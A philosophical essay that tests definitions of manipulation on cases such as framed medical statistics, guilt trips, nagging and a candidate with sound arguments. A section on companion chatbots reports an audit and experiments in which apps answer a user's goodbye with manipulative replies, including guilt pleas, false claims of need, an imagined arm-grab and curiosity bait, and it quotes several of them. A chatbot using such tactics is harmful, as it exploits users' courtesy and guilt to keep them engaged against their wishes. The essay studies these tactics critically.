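On the strictest reading, a manipulator bypasses these capacities by using a method that does not engage them at all. There are extreme examples in the philosophy of free will. Harry Frankfurt imagined a man named Black who can control what happens in another man's brain and so determine what he chooses. In a case by Alfred Mele, a dean who wants an academic named Beth to work harder hires psychologists to brainwash her. They remove the values that were holding her back and install new ones.

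Subliminal advertising would be a more ordinary example if it worked as people imagine. A "Drink Coke" message, shown too briefly to notice, would make viewers want the drink without giving them anything to think about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, popular accounts almost certainly exaggerate the power of such methods wildly.

Most manipulation is not like this. In a case that Gorin calls Election, a presidential candidate who is very sceptical about religion quotes Scripture at his rallies to attract religious conservatives. They infer that he is like them and vote for him partly because of this. He seems to manipulate them, but he doesn't bypass their rational capacities, because he relies on their ability to draw the inference. The strict reading also excludes all the tactics that Irving might use on Tonya.

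Eric Cave proposed a less extreme idea of bypassing. He distinguishes a person's concerns, which are conscious, from their unconscious motives, and calls influence that works through those motives "motive manipulation". Cave does not claim that all manipulation works this way, and Ms Jackson's case suggests he is right not to. Her wish to avoid a dangerous treatment is entirely conscious, and she declines because she has considered a figure her doctor gave her.

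### Creating a flaw or exploiting one

Even if manipulators often engage people's reasoning, perhaps they always subvert it. On Gorin's first reading, to subvert reasoning is to actively interfere with it by causing psychological states that prevent the target's rational capacities from working properly. He supports this reading with two cases. In Theater, which comes from Cave, a man has grudgingly agreed to go to the opening of a play with a friend. On the way, he plays on her compulsive tendency to check the stove, so that she turns back and they miss the play, as he intended. In Legislation, officials want to pass a law that will increase their power and enrich their patrons. They spread frightening statements through a compliant media and then present the law as a security measure.

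Both cases fit the definition. The friend has decided to go to the play, but her compulsion prevents her from acting on that decision. Fear makes the citizens give too much weight to anything that seems to make them safer, so they judge the law badly.

Gorin thinks Futile Treatment is a counterexample to this reading. Dr Rasmussin only exploits a flaw that human reasoning already has. He does not frighten Ms Jackson so badly that she can't think, or provoke a compulsion in her, and she can still deliberate and act on her conclusion.

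The contrast is less sharp than Gorin suggests, since the friend's compulsion also existed before anyone exploited it. A defender of active interference could say that each manipulator triggers an existing weakness, and that the doctor causes an exaggerated sense of risk by doing so. But the defender would then have to count Ms Jackson's one misjudged risk as a state that stops her reason from working properly. Almost any mistake would qualify by that standard, and the definition would no longer be limited to the overwhelming fears and urges that made it plausible.

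### What reasoning is for

On Gorin's next reading, an influence subverts reason if it works by preventing the target's rational capacities from doing their job, even if the manipulator did not create the flaw. On the narrow version, that job is to help people achieve their own ends, given their beliefs, values and preferences. Ms Jackson's ends are to improve her health and prolong her life, and by her own standards a 90 per cent chance of survival is worth taking. The doctor's wording makes her act against those ends, so he subverts her reason in the narrow sense.

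The first of Gorin's two counterexamples is a severely depressed patient who cannot bring herself to make a decision that her own considered judgement supports. Her doctor chooses a frame that gets her to make it. The frame helps her achieve her ends, and Gorin describes it as a kind of substitute for the capacities that depression has impaired. He still counts this as manipulation, although he thinks it is not wrong in any respect. Objecting that it can't be manipulation if it isn't wrong assumes a moralised definition, so a defender of the narrow reading needs a different reply, such as that the doctor is supporting the patient's judgement, much as a friend might by reminding her of it.

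The second counterexample, Lucrative Suicide, involves no bias or illness. After long reflection, Jacques has concluded that without God, life would be meaningless and he would have no reason to go on living. He believes in God, so he wants to live. His cousin James, who will inherit money when Jacques dies, presents him with the most powerful arguments he can find against God's existence. Jacques considers them carefully, accepts them and kills himself. James has not interfered with Jacques's reasoning, and the act is rational given what Jacques believes and values, but it seems clear to Gorin that James manipulated him.

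On the wide version, the function of the rational capacities is to guide people towards what they have reason to do, whether or not they recognise those reasons. If Jacques is wrong that a godless life is not worth living, James has led him to do something that the reasons do not support. Gorin points out that Claudia Mills's definition, on which manipulators disguise bad reasons as good ones, needs a small change to cover this. James exploits the fact that Jacques already mistakes a bad reason for a good one, without disguising anything himself.

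The wide version distinguishes normative from motivating reasons. God's non-existence moves Jacques, but it may not count in favour of his suicide. The drawback is that an observer must know what people have reason to do before deciding whether anyone manipulated them, and Ms Jackson's case shows how difficult this can be. If Dr Rasmussin is right that the treatment would do her little good and that someone else needs it more, she may really have most reason to decline it. His choice of statistic then guides her towards the right decision, and the wide version no longer clearly counts it as manipulation. Gorin similarly objects that Noggle's 1996 account overlooks manipulators who believe they are steering people towards the right choice.

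A definition could avoid this result by considering how people reach a decision as well as what they decide. Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". Massimo Renzo's more recent account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, covers people who do what they have reason to do, but for the wrong reason. Ms Jackson fits this description, because the good reasons for declining the treatment are its futility and other patients' needs, but she declines out of an exaggerated fear of it.

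Gorin does not think any repair of this kind will save the dominant view, because he believes people can manipulate others by giving them only good reasons and sound arguments. Such cases concern the influencer's motives more than the target's reasoning. Renzo's version has a separate problem, because philosophers distinguish many kinds of reason, including moral, prudential, subjective and objective ones. Ms Jackson has a prudential reason to want the treatment and perhaps a moral reason to give it up, so whether her doctor interferes with her response to "her reasons" depends on which kind the definition means.

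### Influence that the target does not notice

Ms Jackson hears the statistic but does not realise that its wording has changed her mind. Some writers consider this lack of awareness the essential feature of manipulation. The political theorist Alan Ware suggested in 1981 that a manipulated person does not know or understand how the influence on her works. The best-known version is Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's hidden influence account from 2019, which adds that the target could not easily have noticed the influence.

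On this account, manipulation seems hostile to reason because people cannot critically examine an influence they do not notice. The account also distinguishes manipulation from arguments and threats, which work only if people notice them. Klenk, writing alone in 2021, rejects the account but regards this clear boundary as its main attraction.

Whether the account covers Ms Jackson depends on what has to be hidden. She could work out the survival rate by subtracting ten from a hundred, but she could not easily discover that she would have decided differently if she had heard that rate first. The Geneva survey suggests that experience would not help her much, since the doctors were as susceptible as the patients. The account therefore handles framing well if it requires the way the influence works to be hidden, rather than the information.

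Open guilt trips are the standard objection. When Barnhill's Janice cancels her holiday, she may know that her father is trying to make her feel guilty. Klenk adds a case from Gorin in which a recovering alcoholic and a colleague compete for a promotion. Her rival drinks in front of her, offers her alcohol and describes the pleasures of being drunk, without hiding that he wants her to relapse. After a stressful event she gives in, her work suffers and he gets the job. Klenk also imagines Zaire, an expert in online advertising who has no plans to have children. As she approaches thirty, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows why they are there and tries to ignore them, but she begins to doubt her decision.

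Jongepier and Klenk mention two possible replies for defenders of the hidden influence account. The first is that open guilt trips are really coercion. This is implausible for Janice, who can still go on holiday, though this would upset her parents. The second reply distinguishes two kinds of awareness. Zaire may know in general that advertisers target her and still not notice when an advertisement affects her. This reply is somewhat plausible in her case, but it does not help with Janice, who feels the guilt and knows who is causing it.

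Klenk also objects to how the account treats failed manipulation. Suppose a car salesman appeals to a customer's pride by asking what his colleagues will think when they see him in the car. According to Susser and colleagues, the salesman has not manipulated the customer if the customer sees through this. Klenk thinks this makes manipulation depend too much on the target, and that a lucky discovery should not change whether manipulation occurred. The objection is not decisive, because other words for influence, such as "deceive", work the same way. A liar has not deceived someone who recognises the lie, but has tried to. An account of manipulation can likewise distinguish between manipulating someone and trying to. The open cases are more damaging to the account, because the influence succeeds while the target is aware of it.

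Bělohrad instead requires only that the influencer's intention be hidden. Whitfield similarly defines manipulation partly by methods that obscure the influencer's intentions and make them deniable. The requirement fits Dr Rasmussin very well, because he appears to be informing a patient so that she can decide, when he has already decided and wants her to agree. It also fits the candidate in Election, who wants voters to think that he shares their faith.

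But manipulators don't have to hide their intention either. The rival who drinks in front of his colleague is open about what he wants, and so are teenagers who pressure a friend to smoke. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is doubtful that such tactics work, or count as manipulation, only when the people using them could plausibly deny their aims. These cases make it hard to include concealment in the definition, although it is a common means of manipulation and perhaps the usual one with statistics.

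### Non-rational influence that seems innocent

The accounts so far tend to exclude too much. An obvious remedy is to define manipulation as any influence that introduces something non-rational into a person's deliberation. That would cover framing, guilt trips and Zaire's advertisements, but also much that few people would call manipulation.

Graphic health warnings are one example. A photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet may tell a smoker nothing new, and it works by causing disgust and fear. Appealing to the Golden Rule is another. A parent who asks a child "How would you feel if she did that to you?" is appealing to the child's feelings as much as to any fact. Wearing a smart suit to a job interview is a third. Clothes chosen for one occasion are poor evidence of what someone is like on an ordinary working day, but candidates still hope the suit will make a good impression.

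One response is to accept that these are all manipulation and add that they are harmless. A non-moralised definition permits this, but the response doesn't explain why Dr Rasmussin's statistic is different from a photograph of a lung. "It is non-rational" would no longer explain the difference, because it would apply to both.

A different response is to widen the idea of reason to include some emotions. As Jongepier and Klenk note, anger can be a rational response to injustice. Fear of lung cancer can be rational too. A smoker may know the statistics without feeling their importance, and the photograph can make the feeling match the danger. An equally frightening picture on a packet of harmless sweets would produce fear where there was nothing to be afraid of, and that would look like manipulation.

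This comparison gives the right results, but it relies on the trickery account's standard for when fear is fitting, so the idea of bypassing reason no longer distinguishes the two packets by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly concludes that once some appeals to emotion count as rational, the theorist has to say which ones are manipulative, and that this is close to the question the definition was supposed to answer.

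The interview suit is harder to explain in terms of fitting emotions. One plausible difference from the doctor's choice of statistics is that interviewers expect candidates to dress up and can allow for it. Patients don't usually expect their doctors to choose between two versions of a statistic for effect, so they don't allow for it. The suit also gives interviewers a little relevant information, since it shows that the candidate knows the convention and will follow it.

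### Nudges and unavoidable frames

Nudges are the main practical test of these accounts, because many nudges rely on mental shortcuts and biases that operate outside awareness. Nudges that simply present information more clearly seem the least manipulative, although even a nutrition label can steer shoppers towards thinking about health instead of taste. A surgeon's choice to quote the survival rate is more controversial, as is a cafeteria manager's decision to put healthy food at eye level so that customers will pick it.

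Philosophers have reached no consensus about which psychological mechanisms make a nudge manipulative, and the different readings of "bypass or subvert" give different verdicts on the cafeteria. On the narrow version, the verdict depends on the customer. The display helps someone who wants to eat better and keeps forgetting, but it may work against someone who has thought about it and prefers cake, so the manager would be manipulating some customers and not others with the same display. On the wide version, the verdict depends on whether people have most reason to choose healthy food, which critics of paternalistic policies dispute. On the hidden influence account, a sign explaining the arrangement might stop it from being manipulation, even if customers went on choosing the same food.

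Some defenders of nudges think they can avoid this dispute because every choice has to be framed somehow. Even a doctor who gives both the survival rate and the death rate must put one of them first, and a cafeteria manager must put something at eye level. These defenders argue that if some influence is unavoidable, choosing it deliberately is not manipulation.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies with an analogy. A man is travelling to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he cannot help bumping into people. He notices a rival for the job and deliberately bumps him out of the door as it closes, to make him late. Some bumping was inevitable, but that does not excuse what he did. Similarly, the fact that people are always subject to some accidental non-rational influence does not by itself entitle anyone to use such influence on purpose.

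The reply succeeds against the argument from unavoidability, but it does not show that deliberate framing is wrong. The man on the subway harms his rival for his own advantage, whereas a surgeon may choose a frame for the patient's good. The analogy also does not settle whether deliberate framing is manipulation. One surgeon might mention the survival rate out of habit, and another because she knows it will persuade. Their patients may reason in the same way. If only the second surgeon is manipulating anyone, as most accounts imply, the difference lies in her intention, not in any effect on the patient's reasoning.

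Doctors may also have more choice than the argument assumes. Gigerenzer recommends giving both figures, for example that five years after surgery 90 per cent of patients are alive and 10 per cent are dead. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* describes an experiment, on a different kind of problem, in which the framing effect disappeared when the description said both how many people would be saved and how many would die.

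People who see both figures can respond much like those who see only the positive one. In *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, participants who saw both the survival and the death rates leaned towards surgery, as did those who saw only the survival rates. Those who saw only the death rates were less inclined to choose it. The review *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients* describes a study with a similar pattern, in which participants found a more toxic but more effective treatment less desirable when they read only the negative version than when they read the positive version or both.

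If these results apply to simple statistics like Dr Rasmussin's, the survival rate alone is a better substitute for full information than the death rate alone. Patients who hear only the survival rate may choose roughly as they would if they heard both. By giving only the death rate, Dr Rasmussin moves Ms Jackson away from the choice she would probably have made if he had told her both.

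## Pressure, tested on nagging, guilt trips and chatbots that resist a goodbye

A teenager who asks his parents for a new phone every day hides nothing from them. Nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips are hard to miss, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, but people commonly count all of them as manipulation, which neither deception nor hidden influence can explain.

Nagging makes it more unpleasant to refuse. On the first day, the parents can say no and get on with their evening. By the third week, saying no starts another argument that saying yes would avoid, although the phone is no better value than before. Dunstan (2023), in *Manipulation and Influence*, describes manipulative pressure as making one of the target's options less acceptable, whereas coercion would make it unacceptable.

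### Pressure on a scale

An early version of the pressure account comes from medical ethics. In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who needs a drug. His physician makes it clear that she will be upset if he refuses it, and this intimidates him into agreeing. In the passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, the patient is still not convinced that he should take the drug. He agrees because he hopes for a better relationship with his doctor, whose role and authority make her "awkward and difficult to resist". Faden, Beauchamp and King count such cases, which fall between convincing the patient that the drug is best and coercing him, as manipulation.

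The patient could refuse without overwhelming difficulty, so the physician does not coerce him. But she does more than warn him. A warning would be about what the disease will do if he refuses treatment, which doesn't depend on her. She adds her displeasure as a further consequence, and it has no bearing on whether the drug will help. The case is less clearly different from an ordinary incentive, since the patient gains a better relationship with the doctor. Faden and her co-authors distinguish the two by how hard the patient finds it to say no.

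The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg placed methods of influence on a spectrum from most to least forceful: compulsion, coercion, manipulation, persuasion, enticement and simple requests. Presumably, ordinary incentives are enticements and honest warnings are a kind of persuasion, so both are less forceful than manipulation. Feinberg drew the line between forcing people to act and merely getting them to act "somewhere in the manipulation or persuasion part of the scale", so some manipulation may count as forcing.

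Michael Kligman and Charles Culver (1992) considered the influencer's aim as well as the force used. They call influence manipulative when the influencer stops trying in good faith to convince the target that the act makes sense by the target's own assessment. Instead, he tries to engineer agreement by deliberately pressing on what he takes to be the "manipulable features" of the target's motivation. Coercion uses incentives so strong that it would be unreasonable to expect any rational person to resist them.

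This definition handles warnings well, because someone who gives an honest warning is still trying to convince. It also fits Dunstan's example of a person who offers a neighbour £100 to paint a fence. Dunstan thinks this person has simply hired the neighbour. The neighbour can judge for himself whether the job is worth the money. Dunstan thinks it may be different to offer a very poor person money to do something humiliating. Kligman and Culver could say that whoever makes this offer is relying on the poor person's desperation, not on the offer being sensible to accept.

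Cohen objects that the amount of pressure does not separate manipulation from coercion. He imagines a gang member who threatens to beat a man up unless he hands over his shoes, and a rich man who likes toying with people and offers a million dollars for the same shoes. The million dollars may be harder to resist than the threat, but people normally call the threat coercive and the offer manipulative. The objection counts against Feinberg's spectrum and against the philosopher Marcia Baron's claim that manipulative threats differ from coercive ones "mainly just in the degree of resistibility". Defining coercion as force or a threat that leaves no reasonable alternative avoids the objection, because the rich man threatens nothing. Some readers will also doubt that he is manipulating anyone, since the owner of the shoes would be sensible to sell.

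Another of Cohen's examples shows how hard it can be to tell pressure from a warning. "If you don't accept that job offer, I will leave you!" may be a reminder of a choice's consequences, pressure or outright intimidation, depending on the context. One way to tell is to ask why the speaker would leave. If she has already decided that she cannot go on living as they do, her partner needs to know it. If she would not otherwise think of leaving, she has added that consequence only to make him accept. The same question applies to the physician's displeasure. She may be honestly telling her patient how she will feel, or she may be using her feelings to get his agreement.

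### Rudinow's supposed weakness

If all non-coercive pressure were manipulation, much ordinary bargaining would count. A tenant who withholds rent until the landlord repairs the boiler makes inaction costly, and so do workers who strike, but few people would call either manipulation. Joel Rudinow's "Manipulation" (1978), one of the first philosophical papers on the subject, contains a restriction that might exclude such cases.

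Rudinow first defined attempted manipulation as trying to influence someone's behaviour by deception, by pressure or by playing on a supposed weakness. He then argued that pressure counts only if the influencer aims it at a supposed weakness that he expects will leave the target unable to resist. This made a separate mention of pressure unnecessary, so his final definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, lists only deception and playing on a supposed weakness. The weakness need only be supposed because the definition covers attempts. Someone who tries to shame a colleague into working late has attempted manipulation even if the colleague feels no shame.

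The restriction gives plausible results in several cases. A strike works by hurting an employer's finances and doesn't depend on a flaw in his character. The physician's patient is timid, and a more confident man might have declined. The rival who drinks in front of a recovering alcoholic is relying on an obvious weakness. The teenager is playing on a weakness if he knows that his father will agree to anything to avoid a scene. But if he is just wearing his parents down, the only weakness involved is the ordinary limit of human patience.

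The proposal then depends on what counts as a weakness. Barnhill ends her draft with a similar proposal, that manipulation makes someone succumb to a weakness. She defines a weakness as a trait or disposition that makes a person likely to fall short of ideals in a way that typically does not serve that person's self-interest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle's Mistake Account ties manipulative pressure specifically to weakness of will.

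Cohen has a case that neither proposal fits easily. A shrewd beggar follows a family until they enter an expensive chocolate shop, then asks the father for money. The father is in no hurry, his hand is already in his pocket and his children are watching. He often gives to charity and wants to set his children an example, so he gives. Cohen thinks the beggar has manipulated the father, although the father has acted on his own values.

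Generosity and a wish to set a good example are not weaknesses in Barnhill's sense. Rudinow could use "weakness" more loosely, for anything in a person that an influencer expects to be irresistible. That would cover the father, but it might also cover a landlord who cannot afford to go without his rent, in which case the restriction would no longer exclude ordinary bargaining. A defender of the stricter sense could reply that the beggar has only chosen a good moment to ask. This reply seems at least as reasonable as Cohen's verdict.

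### The man on the water tower

*Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) quotes at length Rudinow's best-known example, in which a man named Smith asks a psychiatric clinic to admit him. He claims he has had a terrible fight with his wife and, unless he is admitted, will get drunk, brawl, and end up in the emergency ward or in jail. The admitting officer refuses because the clinic is overburdened. Smith answers that he will climb the water tower and make such a scene that the officer will have to admit him. Half an hour later he comes back with policemen, who say they talked him down and suggest keeping him overnight. The clinic admits him.

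Rudinow had no doubt that Smith had manipulated both the policemen and the admitting officer. Smith tricked the policemen into believing that he might kill himself. The officer need not have believed anything false, since Smith had announced his plan in advance. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's retelling, the officer is a psychiatrist who sees through the act, but the hospital's rules force her to admit him once the police request it, so Smith changes her options without changing her beliefs.

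Noggle calls what Smith does to the police psychological manipulation and what he does to the officer situational manipulation. Rudinow's final definition can cover both, because Smith influences the officer by deceiving the police. But situational manipulation does not require deception. In a case from Barnhill, a couple discuss a camping trip that only one of them wants. That partner calls out to the children, "Who wants to go on a camping trip?", and they cheer. The other partner agrees to go rather than disappoint them.

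In politics, for example, legislators who oppose a bill may attach a "poison pill", an amendment so unappealing that the bill's supporters vote against the whole bill. The political scientist William Riker called such tactics "heresthetic" and described them as "structuring the world so you can win". Noggle distinguishes them from gerrymandering, the redrawing of electoral districts to favour one party. Unlike a poison pill, which gets legislators to change their votes, gerrymandering changes the result without changing anyone's decision. It is therefore doubtful that gerrymandering manipulates the voters, as opposed to the election.

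The boundary between psychological and situational influence is hard to draw. Claudia Mills distinguished changing the external features of a choice from changing the chooser's attitudes, and preferred to reserve "manipulation" for some changes of the second kind. If Irving threatens to end his friendship with Tonya unless she does as he wishes, he changes her external options, because she can no longer both go her own way and keep his friendship. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this tampers with her mind at least as directly as Iago tampers with Othello's by planting a handkerchief, yet Mills's distinction seems to put the two cases in different categories.

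Barnhill distinguishes manipulating a person from manipulating a situation by how the target responds. Manipulating a person means making her respond in a less than ideal way, whether by talking to her or by changing her surroundings. Manipulating a situation means changing it so that the ideal response is the one the influencer wants. Planting the handkerchief therefore counts as manipulating Othello, as Iago's lies do, because it makes him respond badly. Irving's threat could be either kind. If the friendship is worth more to Tonya than her plan, she is right to give in and he has manipulated her situation. If she gives in because she panics at anyone's displeasure, he has manipulated her.

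This distinction also explains the parents who are right that peace is worth the price of a phone, whom the trickery account could not cover. Like the admitting officer, they respond sensibly to a situation that someone else has made worse for them. But Barnhill has no single account of both kinds and sets the situational kind aside. Noggle's 1996 definition also leaves it out.

Counting pressure as manipulation risks including too much. In an example from Dunstan, someone keeps his favourite library room for himself by turning up the heating whenever he is away, so that other readers choose cooler rooms. This looks manipulative. A city that charges motorists to drive into the centre also makes one option less attractive without forbidding it, and most people would not call that manipulation. The city announces its charge and its reasons, but openness cannot fully explain the difference,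 because the teenager is open too.

### Chatbots that answer a goodbye

Companies market companion chatbots as friends, romantic partners or sources of emotional support. Many of these companies earn money from subscriptions, advertising or in-app purchases, so they profit when people stay longer. Some users say goodbye before they leave, as they would to a person. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found a farewell in 11.5 per cent of 20,810 conversations with the app Flourish and in 23.2 per cent of 2,650 conversations with an older chatbot, Cleverbot. In very long conversations, the share rose above half.

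The researchers tested how Flourish, PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai and Chai reply when a user says goodbye. The language model GPT-4o played the user and, after four exchanges, sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and identified six tactics by reading them. Two coders then sorted the replies into these tactics.

The coders found emotional manipulation in 59 per cent of PolyBuzz's replies, 57 per cent of Talkie's, 31 per cent of Replika's, 26.5 per cent of Character.ai's and 13.5 per cent of Chai's. They found none in replies from Flourish, a wellness app owned by a public benefit corporation. Across the other five apps, 374 of 1,000 replies were manipulative, or 37.4 per cent. The paper's abstract gives 37 per cent as the share of all 1,200 farewells, but the figure is 31 per cent when Flourish is included. The coders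 relied on their own judgement of what was manipulative, so the audit shows how common such replies were but does not test any definition of manipulation.

The most common tactic, in 34 per cent of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. In other replies, the chatbot implied that leaving would hurt it (21 per cent), pressed the user to answer a question (20 per cent) or hinted at something the user would miss (16 per cent). In 13 per cent, it wrote as if it could physically stop the user or refuse permission to leave, and in 3 per cent it ignored the farewell. Some replies used more than one tactic.

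De Freitas and colleagues then tested five of these tactics on 1,161 adults. Each participant talked for 15 minutes with Jessie, a chatbot that ran on GPT-4, and then sent a ready-made farewell. Jessie answered with either a polite goodbye or one of five replies taken from the audit. Participants could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Jessie's reply to the farewell | Average time before leaving | Average messages sent |
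|---|---|---|
| A polite goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.93 |
| "You're leaving already? We were just starting to get to know each other!" | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| "Wait, what? You're just going to leave? I didn't even get an answer!" | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| A description of grabbing the user's arm, with "No, you're not going" | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
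| "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 98 seconds | 3.60 |

All five replies kept people in the conversation longer than the polite goodbye did. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" reply worked as well after a five-minute conversation as after a 15-minute one. People who received it were more curious than those who got a polite goodbye, but they did not expect more enjoyment from continuing.

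The manipulative replies prolonged conversations only briefly, and participants spent much of the added time trying to leave. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the participant had sent at least one more message after a manipulative reply. In about three-quarters of them, the participant repeated that they were going. Each paid participant had only one conversation, so these experiments do not show whether such replies make people use an app more over weeks or months.

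### Which replies are pressure

"Please don't leave, I need you!" has the form of a guilt trip. It discourages the user from leaving by presenting them as responsible for someone else's distress, much as Janice's father did when she planned her holiday. Janice's parents can at least worry about her, but unless the chatbot can suffer, its plea is also trickery, because leaving would not cause the distress it implies. The plea can still be pressure. A robber with an unloaded gun coerces a victim who thinks it is loaded, and a false claim of need can similarly pressure someone who half believes it.

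The complaint about leaving already is milder. A human friend could say the same thing to express disappointment, without manipulating anyone. As a standard reply to a farewell, it applies slight pressure by making it feel a little rude to leave. The complaint about not getting an answer applies more. Jessie made it regardless of what had come before, so some participants probably had no question left to answer, which made the complaint a trick as well as pressure.

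The arm-grabbing reply imitates coercion. No one could actually hold the participants back, and the screen had a button for ending the conversation. If the reply put any pressure on them, it came from the unpleasantness of defying someone. Many responded with irritation, and one asked, "Are you threatening me?" Replies that ignore a farewell are the hardest to classify. They contain nothing false, and the only obvious burden they add is that the user must either say goodbye again or leave without an answer.

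"One more thing" is not pressure, because it offers a reason to stay without making leaving any worse. If the chatbot then says something the user is glad to hear, the reply is an ordinary incentive. If nothing worth hearing follows, it is bait, which the trickery account explains as arousing a curiosity that the facts do not justify. That account also covers a reply that the paper quotes from its review of the apps, in which a chatbot that has taken no selfie says it took one today and asks whether the user wants to see it.

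The participants' own reports only partly support the idea that pressure kept them there. Guilt did not explain why anyone stayed longer, even after the plea not to leave. De Freitas and colleagues had expected this, because people rarely feel guilty towards someone they have just met. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages and wrote more words, apparently because they were answering back. Curiosity helped explain the effect of "one more thing", but in the follow-up experiment it accounted for only about six or seven seconds of extra time.

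Politeness may have mattered more than guilt. Over half of those who kept chatting after the plea, or after the complaint that they were leaving already, answered courteously, as did 43.5 per cent of those who kept chatting after the arm-grabbing reply. One person offered to come back "maybe after 8:00 pm EST". Such courtesy fits Rudinow's idea of a weakness fairly well. It is usually a good trait, but it does little for someone who wants to stop talking to a program that probably has no feelings to hurt. Rudinow also requires the manipulator to aim at the weakness, and whether a chatbot can do that depends on whether it can intend anything.

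In a final experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and judged it. They rated all five as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. On a scale from 0 to 100, their intention to stop using such an app averaged 74 after the arm-grabbing reply and 70 after the plea, against 46 after the neutral goodbye. It averaged 43 after "one more thing", which was not significantly different from the neutral goodbye. The company therefore had little reason to avoid "one more thing", which kept people longest and did so without pressure.

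### What the account leaves undefined

An account that made pressure necessary for manipulation would leave out "one more thing" and many other cases. Cohen, for example, mentions someone who lists his preferred option first because he knows that the order affects what people choose. Most pressure theorists avoid this problem by claiming only that pressure is sufficient for manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore calls it somewhat artificial to treat pressure as a theory of all manipulation.

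The more modest claim is easier to defend, but it leaves open what pressure has in common with other kinds of manipulation. If manipulation is either trickery or pressure, a plea not to leave and a teaser about one more thing both count, but the definition gives no reason to call both manipulation. Rudinow's final definition has the same gap, since it requires either deception or playing on a weakness.

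Even as a sufficient condition for manipulation, pressure needs limits. At the weaker end, the condition must exclude strikes and road charges, and Rudinow's appeal to weakness does this only if "weakness" has a fairly narrow meaning. At the stronger end, theorists disagree about where coercion begins. Cohen notes that some draw the line where pressure becomes irresistible, and others where responsibility for the decision passes to the influencer. The two lines can fall in different places. The physician's patient could have refused the drug, so she did not coerce him by the first standard, but she did by the second if her authority made the decision more hers than his.

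## Failure to track reasons, tested on a candidate with sound arguments

A candidate who wins an election with sound arguments doesn't pressure anyone or exploit any bias. Gorin thinks she may still be manipulating her voters, because people can manipulate others by giving them only good reasons. If he is right, manipulation doesn't have to involve any fault in what the target believes, feels or decides.

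### Candidate Green and the lie that nobody tells

In Gorin's Global Warming case, Candidate Green runs for US President only because she wants to cut greenhouse gas emissions sharply. She knows she will lose if she makes this the centre of her campaign, so she asks polling experts which issues matter most to voters and adopts the popular position on everything except emissions, whether or not she agrees with it. She argues persuasively for these positions and wins. In office she aggressively pursues her emissions policies, which most of her voters oppose. Gorin stipulates that the popular policies are correct, so people who voted for her because of them had good reason to.

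In Trust Me, a man plans to tell a woman a lie in two months. The lie is so outrageous that she may not believe it, so he spends the two months earning her trust. He gives her sensible advice and sound arguments, makes true claims she can easily check, and criticises other people for lying. Just before the two months are up, he has to leave the country for good, and he never tells the lie. Gorin thinks that if she found his journal a year later, she could reasonably conclude that he had been manipulating her all along.

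The man's departure helps answer an objection. Gorin told the story without the departure in a working draft, *Reasons and the Wrongness of Manipulation*. A critic of that version could say that the man's coming lie gave the woman a good reason to distrust him, and that he kept her from responding to that reason. In the published version no lie is coming, so Gorin argues that she lacks this reason.

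### Why most earlier definitions miss these cases

Neither Green nor the man in Trust Me bypasses anyone's reason, since both rely on people to follow an argument. They don't subvert it either, even on the wide version of that view, because their arguments lead people to conclusions that the reasons support.

Mills's definition fails too, because it requires manipulators to disguise bad reasons as good ones. Gorin finds this in tension with her claim that a manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers" and cares only about whether they work. Someone with that attitude will use a good reason whenever it works better than a bad one, and then has nothing to disguise.

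Whether Noggle's 1996 account covers Green depends on what she thinks of the popular policies, which Gorin doesn't say. If she privately thinks that one of them is foolish, she is trying to give voters a belief that she considers false. That is manipulation by the influencer's standard, even if the policy is good. Green is a clear counterexample to Noggle only if she agrees with the policies but doesn't care about them.

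Accounts based on hidden intentions, such as Bělohrad's, cover both cases. In his draft, Gorin accepts that the man in Trust Me masks his intentions. He also proposes a "Transparency Norm", under which people should not hide their intentions from anyone whose plans or interests those intentions affect. He uses Green and the false friend only against the view that manipulation bypasses or subverts reason. His example of manipulation without deception is the colleague who openly tempts a recovering alcoholic. A trickery theorist can therefore still say that Green deceives her voters about why she is running.

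### Whether Green only conceals a motive

To see how much the concealment matters, suppose Green openly tells voters that she will carry out the popular policies competently but is running to cut emissions. People who vote for her anyway have made a bargain with her, and it is hard to see how she has manipulated them.

But concealing a motive is not enough for manipulation. A candidate who believes in her whole programme may also be running to impress her father, and she does not manipulate voters by keeping quiet about it. Her father's opinion makes no difference to what she will do in office, whereas Green's real aim makes a large difference.

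In a case from Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation*, a politician with no secret programme finds that voters care about saving the environment. She gives them good arguments for protecting it and they elect her, but she does not care about it herself. Klenk counts this as manipulation, but he does not say what she does once elected, which matters. If she drops the subject, she has misled voters about her plans. If she protects the environment as faithfully as a believer because she wants to win again, the voters get what they voted for, and for the reasons she gave them. Many people would call her cynical but not manipulative. Elections are partly a way of getting politicians to serve aims they may not share.

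Gorin has a more convincing example of a true statement with a hidden motive. After a poor performance review, Carlos tells his boss, Lucinda, at the office party that her reorganisation of the company's distribution was brilliant. He believes this, but he would have said it even if he thought she had done badly, because he only wants her to like him. Lucinda learns his real opinion but misunderstands why he is giving it, and a compliment pleases people partly because of what they take the motive to be. An argument for a policy, by contrast, is equally good whoever offers it and for whatever reason.

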